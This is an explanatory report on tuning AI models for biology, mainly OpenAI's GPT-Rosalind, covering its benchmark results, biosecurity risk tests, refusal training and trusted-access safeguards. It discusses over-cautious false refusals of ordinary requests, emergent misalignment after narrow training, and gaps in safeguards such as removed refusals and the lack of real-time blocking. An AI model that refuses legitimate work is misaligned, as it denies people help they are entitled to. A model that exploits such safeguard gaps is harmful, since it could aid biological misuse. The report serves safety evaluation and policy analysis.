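# AI models tuned for the life sciences: safety and evaluation

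## What it means to tune a general AI model for biology

Large language models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Claude are general models, which their developers train for many kinds of task, from drafting letters to writing software. Domain tuning means training a general model further on material from a single field. The leading example in the life sciences is GPT-Rosalind, a series of models that OpenAI provides to vetted organisations. OpenAI reported on the newest version in its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026). A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards at release.

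Developers tune a general model for biology to make it a better research assistant. The subject itself creates a safety problem, because knowledge that helps a laboratory develop a vaccine can also help someone make a weapon. The training may also change which questions the model answers and how it behaves on topics unrelated to biology.

### How a general model is made

Developers first pre-train a model by having a network repeatedly predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. After each prediction, the training procedure slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the theory of language models, this stage supplies a model's knowledge of language, its facts and the beginnings of its reasoning. The text includes plenty of biology. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training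 Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and lists academic and research repositories among the most relevant sites that the company's crawler visited.

A pre-trained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers go on to post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on a much smaller set of instructions paired with good responses. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of model errors, describes the usual next step as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which pushes the model towards answers that people prefer. Reasoning models get a further kind of reinforcement learning. OpenAI explains in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that this training leads a model to produce a long chain of thought before it responds, try different strategies and correct its mistakes.

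Developers also train models to refuse certain requests. This learned behavior depends on the same parameters as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, so later training on something else can disrupt it.

Developers can tune a model for a domain at more than one point in this sequence. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a stage between pre-training and post-training in which developers strengthen chosen skills, such as mathematics or coding, while trying to preserve the rest. Others start from a model that already follows instructions. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) took eight such models from the Qwen family, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and resumed next-token prediction on German medical text. They then blended the new parameters with the original ones to preserve the models'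 ability to follow instructions. The medical text contained 9.5 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the amount used to train GPT-6 Astra. Tuning a model is a much smaller job than making a frontier model, which is one reason so many people can do it.

### Design tools, and models with tools attached

A biological design tool, unlike a tuned general model, is built to work with biological data, such as protein structures or DNA sequences, and not for conversation. A user might supply a binding site on a protein and get back an amino acid sequence that should fold to fit it, but could not ask the tool to summarise a paper. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, compiled a database of 1,196 AI models in biology, nearly half of them for engineering proteins or designing small molecules. Most have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier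 language model.

The phrase "fine-tuned for biology" can describe both language models and biological design tools. Of the models in Epoch AI's database, 253 are fine-tuned versions of another model, most often ESM-2, which learned from protein sequences. A fine-tuned ESM-2 is still a design tool, and teaching it to decline a request in conversation would make no sense. Safety practices differ accordingly. Epoch AI found documented safeguards for 95% of frontier language models and 1.4% of the other models.

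A general model can also be given access to biology tools and databases without any change to its parameters. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra had to predict how a virus that infects bacteria would mutate, and the testers gave it standard sequence-analysis software and several design tools. Tuned models can use tools too, and a good result from the combination does not show how much the tuning contributed. The boundary between general models and design tools is also less sharp than it was. OpenAI reported in November 2026, in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, that its general models can now design proteins themselves.

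### What tuning can change

Tuning a general model for biology is meant to make it more skilled at biology. Suppose a student extracts DNA from a strawberry, runs it on a gel, gets a smear instead of a clean band, and shows a model a photograph of the gel. A general model might list eight possible causes, while a model with more skill in biology would pick out the two that fit the photograph.

Higher ratings for a tuned model's answers can overstate how much it has learned. Doll and colleagues tracked their medical models during training, using multiple-choice questions to test factual knowledge and a second language model to compare free-text answers with those of the untuned original. The judge's preference reached 90% of its eventual gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, while the multiple-choice scores needed 3.5 billion. Marks for clarity and engagement levelled off early, but marks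 for factual accuracy kept rising to the end. The models are small, and the difference in speed is based on only six of them and narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.06). But a separate test also suggests caution, since only two of the eight models improved on health conversations marked against criteria written by physicians.

Tuning can also change which requests a model refuses. Suppose a schoolteacher asks how to grow bread mould for a class and dispose of it safely. An over-cautious model refuses because the question mentions spores and cultures. Refusing a legitimate request like this is called a false refusal. After further training on thousands of biology questions with full answers, the same model might answer, even if it has learnt nothing new about mould. Developers sometimes intend this change, as when OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse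 sophisticated biology queries.

The third possible change is in the model's behaviour outside biology. For example, a biology model asked for a birthday invitation of exactly fifty words might write eighty. Researchers call such losses of ability forgetting, and estimates of their size vary. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026), which proposes a gentler training method, reports that ordinary fine-tuning on medical material lowered a model's average score on general benchmarks, including a test of following instructions, from 86.1 to 81.3. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports low to moderate forgetting in models specialised for code and mathematics, with less in larger models, and finds that gains in the special field rarely improved anything else. A developer who tunes a large model with care may therefore lose little, but has to measure to find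 out. Tuning can also change a model's conduct. In the worst case, called emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of bad examples produces bad behaviour across many areas.

### Dual use at the laboratory bench

Knowledge or skill is dual-use when it serves both beneficial work and deliberate harm. One example is troubleshooting, which every laboratory depends on. A student might follow the written protocol for growing baker's yeast and still find the plate empty. The incubator may have run hot, or the frozen stock may have been dead. An experienced colleague would know where to look after asking two questions. Much of that knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing the work and seldom write it down. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes ordinary work with biological samples as full of "failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting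 observations".

Experiments meant to make something dangerous fail for the same ordinary reasons as other experiments, and those failures protect people as long as the experimenter can't work out the cause. OpenAI argued in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that troubleshooting guidance can be risky in the wrong hands, and in the GPT-6 Astra card it hypothesizes that tacit knowledge and troubleshooting are a main bottleneck for novices. Similar skills appear as both benefits and risks in the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), which lists a test of help with real laboratory protocols among the benefits and a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols among the risks.

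*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) holds that a capability is neutral in itself and becomes risky only through what someone intends and does with it. If so, a developer cannot train a model to troubleshoot for beneficial work without also making it able to troubleshoot for harmful work. The developer has to restrict the model's help based on the kind of request, the amount of detail in the answer, or the identity of the user.

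### Safeguards in the model and around it

A model-level safeguard is a limit trained into the model itself, such as declining harmful requests. A system-level safeguard is a control around the model, such as a classifier, a separate program that checks requests or answers and blocks some of them. OpenAI's 2025 post on biology describes both. The company trains its public models to refuse requests that would enable a biological weapon, and to explain dual-use subjects such as genetic engineering in general terms, without step-by-step detail. It also runs monitors that block suspicious answers and trigger automated review, and people step in where necessary. It can suspend accounts and, in egregious cases, notify the police. Another option is trusted access, which means releasing a model, or a less restricted version of it, only to vetted users or organisations.

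Domain tuning changes a model's parameters, so it can weaken model-level safeguards, on purpose or by accident. It does not affect a separate classifier, but the classifier protects only the copies of the model that the developer runs. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, train the model further, and run it without the classifier.

OpenAI runs its standard safety evaluations with system-level safeguards off to measure how the model behaves on its own. The results therefore describe the model's own protections, not those of the full product that customers use.

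### Uplift and capability thresholds

Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the other resources they have, and it is hard to decide which resources to compare with. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting safety tests in chemistry and biology, researchers often give one group AI tools and a control group basic internet access. But search engines now have AI built in, so the control group may get AI help anyway. Participants may also break the rules, particularly if there is a bonus for success. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) objects to the word "uplift" because it presumes an improvement, and asks researchers to name the AI system, the people, the outcome and the comparison each time. This helps because a chemistry graduate's uplift over a textbook is not the same quantity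 as a history student's uplift over a search engine.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set by the developer, that triggers stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it can give novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. OpenAI must then have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases the model. A model reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or if it can use connected equipment to complete the whole process of making a regulated or new threat without human intervention. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place even during development, and must halt further development until it has specified which safeguards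 would suffice. The wording may change, since eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) that OpenAI was preparing another version in August 2026.

Other companies have adopted much the same idea. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that published biosafety thresholds typically depend on whether a model adds significantly to what people with limited expertise could do with other available resources.

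OpenAI's High threshold compares the model with the tools of 2021, but the control group in a trial has the internet at the time of the trial, where AI is widespread. A trial could therefore find little uplift from a model that would easily meet OpenAI's threshold.

### Benchmark scores, refusal rates and uplift

This kind of threshold concerns what people can do, but the routine assessments are question-and-answer tests of a model. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra's scores on four benchmarks with the performance of human experts, and the model passed the expert baseline on three. As a precaution, OpenAI treats the model as High, but notes that laboratory studies of uplift might change that conclusion.

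One of the four tests shows how refusals can affect a score. It has 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, with an expert baseline of 80%. Astra scored 63.33% (38 questions), well below the baseline, but it had declined 16 questions or answered them only in part. OpenAI counted those 16 as successes, which raised the score to 90.00% (54 questions), above the baseline. This is deliberately an upper bound, since the model might have got some of them wrong. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, leaves refused questions out of the count in its own tests. Here that would give 38 out of 44, or about 86%.

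If a developer trained away the refusals of a model like this, its raw score could rise by twenty points or more without any gain in biological knowledge. Comparing scores before and after domain tuning therefore means little unless refusals are reported too. In its tests for the Critical threshold, OpenAI avoids this problem by also running a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual refusals.

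The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines, and it depends on which requests the tester chose. Developers want a high rate on harmful requests, but a high rate on harmless ones, such as a teacher's questions about mould, is a fault. The rate does not measure how good the model's answers would have been.

Measuring uplift requires human participants. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested biology novices on benchmarks of the kind that developers give to models. Ten participants came from fields such as English and philosophy, and 47 had a scientific or technical background and could program. Such a study judges the novice's final answer, which can be wrong because the novice didn't ask the useful question or didn't believe a correct reply. In a laboratory, the result also depends on manual skill. After trial runs with volunteers, *Measuring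 skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* advises against designing such studies around a single yes-or-no test of uplift. It recommends measuring success at key points along the protocol and recording how people use the AI.

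## GPT-Rosalind: how it was tuned and what its tests showed

OpenAI released three versions of GPT-Rosalind, in April, June and October 2026. The June version is the most informative about domain tuning because OpenAI named the general model it started from and published both models' scores on the same tests. The differences between their scores roughly measure what the tuning changed.

### Three versions and their training

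OpenAI released the first version of GPT‑Rosalind on 16 April. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as a reasoning model for biology, drug discovery and translational medicine, the work of turning laboratory findings into treatments. It is named after Rosalind Franklin, whose research helped reveal the structure of DNA. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI starts offering a biology-tuned LLM* (2026), Yunyun Wang, who leads OpenAI's life sciences products, told reporters that the company had two problems in mind: decades of genome sequencing and protein chemistry have produced more data than one researcher can take in, and biology has split into highly specialised subfields. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported that Joy Jiao, the company's life sciences research lead, described the aim as better fundamental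 reasoning in fields like biochemistry and genomics.

OpenAI did not name a base model or describe the training data in the April announcement. Ars Technica described the model as trained on common biology workflows, and the public learned little more than that. OpenAI compared GPT-Rosalind with GPT-5.4, one of its general models, but never said that it had built GPT-Rosalind from GPT-5.4. If OpenAI started from a different model, the April comparisons mix the effect of tuning with the difference between two base models.

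OpenAI disclosed more in June. It made GPT-Rosalind-5.5 by "incrementally" training GPT-5.5 on data related to beneficial work in the life sciences, and it also trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology queries. It says it did not specifically train the model on virology or the creation of biological threats. It does not disclose how much data it used, where the data came from, or whether the model learned by predicting text, imitating good answers or reinforcement learning. It is also unclear whether OpenAI filtered virology out of the biology data or only refrained from adding more. The difference matters because much of ordinary biology involves viruses. Gene therapists, for example, use harmless ones to carry genes into cells.

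On 30 October, OpenAI published a system card addendum for the third version, which it called GPT-Rosalind-6. OpenAI's help page *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* calls the model GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which places it in the GPT-6 generation. OpenAI offers it to a limited set of approved organisations. The company also still offers the 5.5 model, so the June results describe a model that scientists continue to use.

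### The April tests

OpenAI reported three tests of GPT-Rosalind's usefulness in April. One of them, BixBench, covers bioinformatics, the analysis of biological data by computer, with tasks modelled on real research. OpenAI claimed the best result among models with published scores, though GPT-Rosalind only narrowly beat the company's general model, GPT-5.4. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* gives their scores as 0.751 and 0.732.

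LABBench2 covers a wider range of research work, such as finding papers, querying databases, manipulating sequences and designing protocols. GPT-Rosalind beat GPT-5.4 on 6 of the benchmark's 11 tasks. That count is no evidence that GPT-Rosalind is better, because if two models were equally good and never tied, each would have an even chance of winning six or more tasks. The size of the individual gains could still matter, and OpenAI singled out the gain on CloningQA. That task covers a routine job in molecular biology, in which the model has to work out all the DNA and enzymes needed to copy a piece of DNA and insert it into another.

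For the third test, OpenAI worked with Dyno Therapeutics, a company that uses AI to design gene therapies. The model had to predict how RNA sequences would function and then generate new sequences. Dyno supplied unpublished sequences, so the answers could not have been in the model's training data. OpenAI compared the results with 57 earlier scores from human experts. The model's best submission out of ten ranked above the 95th percentile of the experts on prediction and at around the 84th on generation.

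Taking the best of ten submissions makes a large difference. Suppose each submission were no better than a typical expert's and equally likely to land anywhere among the human scores. The best of ten would average about the 91st percentile and would pass the 95th about 40% of the time. By comparison, the generation result is unremarkable and the prediction result is good but not startling. This comparison slightly understates the model's performance, because ten attempts by one model probably resemble each other more than the work of ten different experts, and so gain less from the selection. OpenAI also doesn't say how many attempts each human score was based on. The best of ten is useful to a scientist only if there is a practical way to identify it.

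The model ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding application, during this test, so the scores reflect both the model and the software. On the day it released GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI also released a plugin that connects Codex to more than 50 biological databases and tools, and users of its general models can use it too. A laboratory without access to GPT-Rosalind could get some of the same help by using the plugin with a general model.

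### What tuning added in June

The June tests are easier to interpret because they compare GPT-Rosalind with GPT-5.5, the model it was tuned from. OpenAI reported four tests of usefulness, each scored by the share of tasks the model got right on the first attempt. It also reported the average number of tokens each model produced, which affects the cost and speed of an answer.

| Test | What it covers | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | Tokens compared with GPT-5.5 |
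|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedChemBench | Medicinal chemistry | 27.5% | 25.1% | 7.2% fewer |
| GeneBench | Genomics and quantitative biology | 21.6% | 20.4% | 31% fewer |
| LifeSciBench | Applied life sciences research | 63.4% | 58.8% | 3.3% more |
| Labwork Bench | Help with laboratory protocols | 63.2% | 55.8% | 5.3% fewer |

MedChemBench tests how well the model can read chemical structures, predict a compound's potency and toxicity, decide how to improve a candidate drug and work out how to make a molecule. In GeneBench, the model works as an agent on realistic data. It plans an analysis, checks data quality, corrects for problems and reaches an answer that someone could act on. LifeSciBench covers six kinds of work, which OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* lists as evidence handling, analysis, design and optimisation, scientific reasoning, validation and operations,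 and translation and communication. Outside experts judge the answers.

The largest gain, 7.4 percentage points, was on Labwork Bench, which tests whether a model can connect a change in a real protocol with its effect on the experiment. For example, a model might have to predict what happens to a yeast culture if the incubator runs five degrees too cool. The data are proprietary, which keeps the answers out of the training text but prevents outsiders from repeating the test.

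All four scores rose, but two rose only slightly. On GeneBench the gain was 1.2 percentage points, and the tuned model still failed nearly four tasks in five. OpenAI gives neither margins of error nor the number of tasks for any of the four tests, so a reader can't tell whether a gain that small is real. OpenAI also designed the tests, with help from industry experts, and it uses LifeSciBench to guide the model's development as well as to measure it. This can lead a developer to fit a model to a style of question even if the questions never enter the training data.

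The efficiency gains are clearer, but OpenAI's marketing makes them look like gains in accuracy. Its product page, *Rosalind*, advertises increases in "performance per token" of 53.7% on GeneBench, 19.6% on Labwork Bench, 18.0% on MedChemBench and 4.42% on LifeSciBench. These figures match the June scores divided by the average number of tokens, relative to GPT-5.5. For GeneBench, the accuracy ratio is 21.6/20.4, or 1.06, and the token ratio is 24,270/16,721, or 1.45, which multiply to 1.54. Nearly all of the advertised 53.7% therefore comes from shorter output. A model that solved exactly the same problems with half the tokens would show a gain of 100%. The measure also changes the order of the results, with GeneBench first despite the smallest gain in accuracy and LifeSciBench last despite the second largest.

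The June and April models are harder to compare because OpenAI did not report BixBench or LABBench2 in the June card and did not run the April model on the four new tests. OpenAI describes the June model as combining GPT-5.5's skill in coding and tool use with stronger biology, so some of the improvement customers noticed between versions may have come from the newer base model.

### The risk tests

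OpenAI separates its usefulness tests from its risk tests, whose results it compares with thresholds for severe harm. It ran six risk tests on the June model and included a third model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which can use roughly ten times as much computation per answer.

| What the test measures | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | 36.4% | 37.3% | 36.73% |
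| Finding errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 53.31% | 44.1% | 49.58% |
| Knowledge relevant to biological risk | 81.1% | 78.3% | 81.67% |
| Troubleshooting in virology | 51.2% | 53.7% | 55.34% |
| Recognising which proteins bind a target | 3.13% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Designing DNA that binds gene-regulating proteins | 13.64% | 13.82% | 16.5% |

The biggest change from GPT-5.5 in either table is the 9.2-point rise on TroubleshootingBench. For this test, scientists with doctorates wrote down protocols they had used. They then introduced realistic mistakes, such as poor mixing of a sample, described the failed result and asked what had gone wrong. The test has three questions on each of 52 protocols, so the gain is about 14 questions out of 156. A score near 50% on a test of this size has a standard error of about four points, so the improvement is probably real, but its size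 is uncertain.

The tests give mixed evidence that tuning made the model a better troubleshooter, for good purposes and bad. Its score on Labwork Bench also rose, but it did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 on two other tests that measure troubleshooting. The result on ProtocolQA is the more puzzling of the two. That test consists of 108 open-ended questions about errors planted in published protocols, and a score of 37% leaves plenty of room to improve. OpenAI doesn't explain why the gain should appear with unpublished protocols and not with published ones.

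The tuned model refuses less than GPT-5.5, so some of its gain could come from answering questions on TroubleshootingBench that GPT-5.5 may have declined. OpenAI reports neither model's refusals on these tests and includes no version of GPT-5.5 with its refusals removed. Either the refusal counts or such a version would have separated new knowledge from greater willingness to answer. The distinction matters less for assessing the danger of the released model, which depends on the help a user can actually get, but it is essential for understanding what domain tuning does to a model.

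OpenAI writes that the tuned model met or exceeded GPT-5.5 on every risk test except virology troubleshooting. This is inaccurate, because OpenAI's own figures show the tuned model slightly behind on two other tests. It trailed by 0.9 points on ProtocolQA, or about one question, and by 0.18 points on the DNA test, or one prompt out of 550. Both results could fairly be called ties.

### Why the tuned model did worse in virology

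GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 2.5 points lower on the virology test than the model OpenAI built it from. SecureBio supplied the questions, which include images and can have several correct answers. OpenAI doesn't explain the drop. The lack of specific training on virology could explain why the score didn't rise, but that alone should have left it unchanged.

The 2.5-point gap may be due to chance. OpenAI does not give the number of virology questions in the card, but on a set of two or three hundred, a gap of that size would be well within random variation. Another possible cause is forgetting, which can happen within biology as well as outside it if the new training strengthens some subfields at the expense of others. The question format may also have contributed. When several options can be right, a model that becomes slightly more or less likely to select an extra option will score differently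 even if its knowledge hasn't changed. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations.

GPT-5.5 Pro beat the tuned model on four of the six tests, though on two of those by less than a point. OpenAI expected this because Pro has a larger computing budget and the tuned model wasn't trained on virology or biological threats. On the test of risk-relevant knowledge, tuning added 2.8 points to GPT-5.5's score and the extra computing added 3.4. On TroubleshootingBench, tuning added 9.2 points and the extra computing added 5.5. A developer worried about a tuned biology model therefore also has to consider what the untuned model can do with more computing, which users can buy without needing specialist training data.

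### Five candidates, one binder

The protein-binding test measures whether a model can recognise a working protein when specialised software can't. Each task presents five candidate proteins, all designed to attach to the same spot on a target. Their sequences are very similar, and AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein structures, rates all five as likely to bind. Laboratory experiments have shown that only one does. The model gets the predicted structures, a computer and a web browser, and must identify the one that binds. OpenAI thinks an AI system would probably need this ability to judge a protein's function from its sequence in order to be useful for attack.

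Picking one of the five candidates at random would be right 20% of the time, and OpenAI set its level for concern at 50%. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 3.13%, far below both. Scoring so far below chance suggests that the model was not simply picking one candidate. OpenAI had not told it how many binders there were, so it could name any number of the five, including none.

The scoring makes this interpretation more likely. OpenAI labels the result "pass@4", which normally means a task counts as solved if any of four attempts succeeds. Four independent random picks, made with no knowledge of biology, would include the right one 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴), which is above OpenAI's level for concern. Models that scored between zero and 3% must usually have been giving some other sort of answer. OpenAI does not describe how it marked a response that named the true binder together with a false one. If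 it marked such responses wrong, a model could have useful knowledge about the five candidates and still score close to zero. So the result shows that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 could not reliably do the task as OpenAI set it, but it is weaker evidence that the model had no relevant skill.

OpenAI's argument for a level as high as 50% is that errors compound. A biological project needs many steps to succeed one after another, and a single unreliable step can sink it. Take a project with five steps, each independent of the others, and multiply the chances:

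- at 20% per step, the project succeeds 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵);
- at 50% per step, it succeeds 3% of the time (0.5⁵);
- at 90% per step, it succeeds 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

Raising the success rate at every step from 20% to 50% still leaves the project almost certain to fail, but raising it to 90% makes success more likely than not. OpenAI therefore expects a real change in what people can do only once success at each step is fairly high. On these numbers, 50% is a cautious threshold for concern.

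The calculation assumes that nobody repeats a failed step, but scientists often do. Suppose the experimenters can tell when a step has failed and can try each step up to three times. A 50% chance per try becomes 87.5% per step, and the whole project succeeds 51% of the time instead of 3%. OpenAI acknowledges that biology is iterative, so its argument depends on experiments also being expensive. If they are cheap, a model with a success rate well below 50% could make a difference. But the model hardly matters when experiments are very cheap, because a laboratory that can test all five candidates will find the binder without AI.

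The DNA test measures whether a model can design DNA sequences that bind strongly to transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off. Other computer models score its designs against those of a freely available program, with no laboratory work. OpenAI would regard the ability as significant if a model beat the program 80% of the time. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 beat it 13.64% of the time.

### High, but not Critical

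OpenAI concluded that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 had reached its High threshold in biology and chemistry but remained below Critical. There was little doubt that the model would reach High, because OpenAI already treated GPT-5.5 as High and further biology training was unlikely to bring it below that threshold. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group approved a safeguards plan that relies mainly on vetting users, since the model refuses less.

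The published results only partly support the conclusion that the model is "not Critical", though it is plausible for a model that improved modestly on its base. The protein and DNA tests bear most directly on whether the model could help an expert develop a new kind of threat, and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 fell far short of the level for concern on both. None of the six tests measures whether the model could run a complete process by itself, an ability that would also make it Critical. OpenAI sets no level for concern on the other four tests in the card, so a reader can't tell what score on TroubleshootingBench, for instance, would have led the company to a different conclusion.

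By October, in the addendum for GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI had replaced its tests of protein binding and DNA design with four new ones, while keeping the four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting. The new tests cover the packaging of a viral shell used in gene therapy, the function of a human protein called SHP2, how coronaviruses enter cells, and how plasmids (small loops of DNA found in bacteria) evolve together with the viruses that infect bacteria. As a result, the June scores on protein binding and DNA design can't be compared with scores for the next generation. Those June scores are already a poor guide to newer models, since OpenAI reported in November that proteins designed by its general GPT-6 models had shown signs of binding to five targets in laboratory tests.

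### The missing results outside biology

A developer who tunes a model for one field needs to know how the tuning affected the model outside that field. In June, OpenAI published no test results for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 outside biology and chemistry. Its stated reasons were that the model's other capabilities are comparable to those of GPT-5.5 and that the model receives the same safety training.

The first reason may well be correct, since larger models tend to forget less when tuned. But "comparable" is a claim about test results. If OpenAI ran the tests, it could have published the results in a short table beside the GPT-5.5 scores. Otherwise, the claim is a prediction, and the losses researchers have measured in other tuned models are reason enough to check it.

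OpenAI mentions two other areas in which it tracks severe risks. It found the model's cybersecurity skills to be "at or below" those of GPT-5.5, without giving figures. That is reassuring about hacking, but "below" could mean that tuning weakened some of the model's computing skills. For AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI development, OpenAI relied on its earlier assessment of GPT-5.5 because the added biology data was unrelated. This argument is sensible for skills, since studying proteins is unlikely to make a model a better AI researcher. It is weaker for conduct, because training in one field can change how a model behaves in others.

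The second reason, about safety training, has a similar weakness. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to answer biology questions that GPT-5.5 would refuse, and this could make the two models behave differently even if they received the same safety training. The effect may be limited to biology, or it may also make the model freer with advice about prescription drugs or household chemicals. Running OpenAI's standard refusal tests on both models would show whether the effect extends beyond biology.

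This matters mainly because scientists also use GPT-Rosalind for the many parts of their work that are not biology. OpenAI lists reviewing literature and writing scientific code among the everyday uses of the 5.5 model. A researcher who asks it to rename ten thousand sequencing files without overwriting any depends on it to follow instructions, and a mistake could set the work back by weeks.

The October addendum gives cybersecurity and AI self-improvement a section each, whereas the June card covered the model's capability in each area in a single sentence. But both are categories of severe risk, and tests in those areas can detect a dangerous new skill but aren't designed to detect whether a model has become worse at following instructions or more likely to invent references.

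## GPT-Rosalind: vetting the users when the model refuses less

In the June system card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI says it trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology queries. But, as with GPT-5.5, it also trained the model to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully enable someone to make a biological weapon. OpenAI calls trusted access the "primary safeguard", so the protection depends mainly on who gets to use the model.

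### What the model still refuses

The statements are compatible because the first concerns how much expertise a question involves and the second concerns its purpose. OpenAI wants GPT-Rosalind to give the details on dual-use subjects that its public models withhold, and to decline only malicious requests. Suppose a gene therapy company asks why its batches of a harmless virus lose activity in storage. A public model might only list common causes, while GPT-Rosalind should work through the company's data and suggest which cause to test first. It should still refuse to help someone who says they plan to make people ill.

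SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) divides biology questions similarly. SecureBio thinks developers should restrict a narrow group of the most dangerous topics, open a wider group of potentially risky topics to verified researchers, and let everyone ask about ordinary biology. GPT-Rosalind's customers have passed a review, so under this scheme the model should discuss the potentially risky topics with them but still refuse the most dangerous ones. However, SecureBio sorts questions by topic, while OpenAI's rule also mentions malice. A vaccine researcher with an honest reason to ask about one of the most dangerous topics might therefore get an answer under OpenAI's rule, but presumably not under SecureBio's scheme.

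Deciding whether to refuse is hardest when a question is technical, could help someone make a weapon and contains no hint of bad intent. People who mean harm will usually leave out their purpose, and they can spread a project over many questions that each look routine. A model that refuses only openly malicious requests will answer them, but inferring malice from the subject would mean refusing some honest scientists, which OpenAI was trying to avoid. The system card contains no borderline examples or refusal rates, so outsiders can't tell how OpenAI balanced these two risks.

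Biodefence work makes the problem worse. OpenAI accepts government applicants who assess biological threats, and assessing a threat means asking how it might work. An attacker could ask the same question in the same words, so the only difference is who is asking, which OpenAI is much better placed to check than the model is.

### Four safeguards, and no blocking in real time

OpenAI relies on vetting, limits trained into the model, monitoring with enforcement, and contractual security duties. When vetting applicants, it considers whether the organisation has a legitimate life sciences mission, a credible use for the model, suitable governance and the ability to control access. It also runs business verification and compliance screening on non-government applicants to catch fraud. According to OpenAI's help page, a verified member of the organisation applies and describes the research. After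 the review, a verified owner or administrator accepts the terms and authorises activation. Approval of one university laboratory does not cover the rest of the university.

OpenAI mostly vets organisations and leaves much of the choice of individual users to them. In a typical company workspace, the owner puts approved employees in a group and switches the model on for that group. For the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, OpenAI requires approval for the user as well as the organisation, but its help page doesn't explain what checks that involves.

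OpenAI relaxed only the biology refusals in GPT-Rosalind-5.5. The model keeps the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5 and refuses, for example, to help with malware or password theft. This probably hinders scientists little, since few need such help for work like analysing a genome.

OpenAI monitors use by combining automated classifiers, warning signs across an account or organisation, information from the customer and, where available, specialist review. It looks for weapons work, malicious hacking, unauthorised access and use that doesn't fit the customer's approved purpose. Reviewers can compare a customer's activity with that purpose, which they can't do for an anonymous member of the public. If a company is approved to design enzymes for laundry detergent and one of its accounts begins asking about human viruses, reviewers have a reason to look closer, even if each question is innocent on its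 own. OpenAI can then ask the customer for an explanation, narrow or revoke access, or require the customer to fix a security problem.

How well this works will vary, because OpenAI says its review depends on how a customer has deployed the model and what information is available. Reviewers would presumably have less to examine if a customer had Zero Data Retention, an option under which OpenAI does not store the customer's prompts and answers. Approval for GPT-Rosalind doesn't by itself switch this option on.

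The contract's security terms require customers to manage identities and administrator rights, give access only to people with a legitimate need, and remove it when the need ends. Customers must also train new users and set up controls against insider threats. OpenAI's standard approvals cover only internal work, so customers may not share passwords or offer the model to outsiders through their own products.

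OpenAI blocks unsafe answers from its flagship models in real time, but chose not to do so for GPT-Rosalind-5.5. It still runs classifiers to detect misuse and prompt a review. If a user gets a dangerous answer, OpenAI can close the account, but the user will already have the answer.

The system card gives no reason for this choice. One likely reason is that a filter built for the public would block many of the answers that OpenAI trained the model to give. But OpenAI could have used a narrower filter, as it does in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which gives selected institutions less restricted versions of its general models. Those models can go into more detail on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocks answers associated with weaponization or other acute risks. An equally narrow filter on GPT-Rosalind should interrupt few legitimate projects, apart perhaps from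 some in biodefence, and it would provide a backup when the model fails to refuse. Later review is more useful in biology than in hacking, because laboratory work can take weeks or months and OpenAI may have time to act if it notices the exchange.

### From US companies to university laboratories

OpenAI began offering GPT-Rosalind in April to qualified Enterprise customers in the United States. The first users included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna and the Allen Institute, a nonprofit research organisation. OpenAI has since widened eligibility several times.

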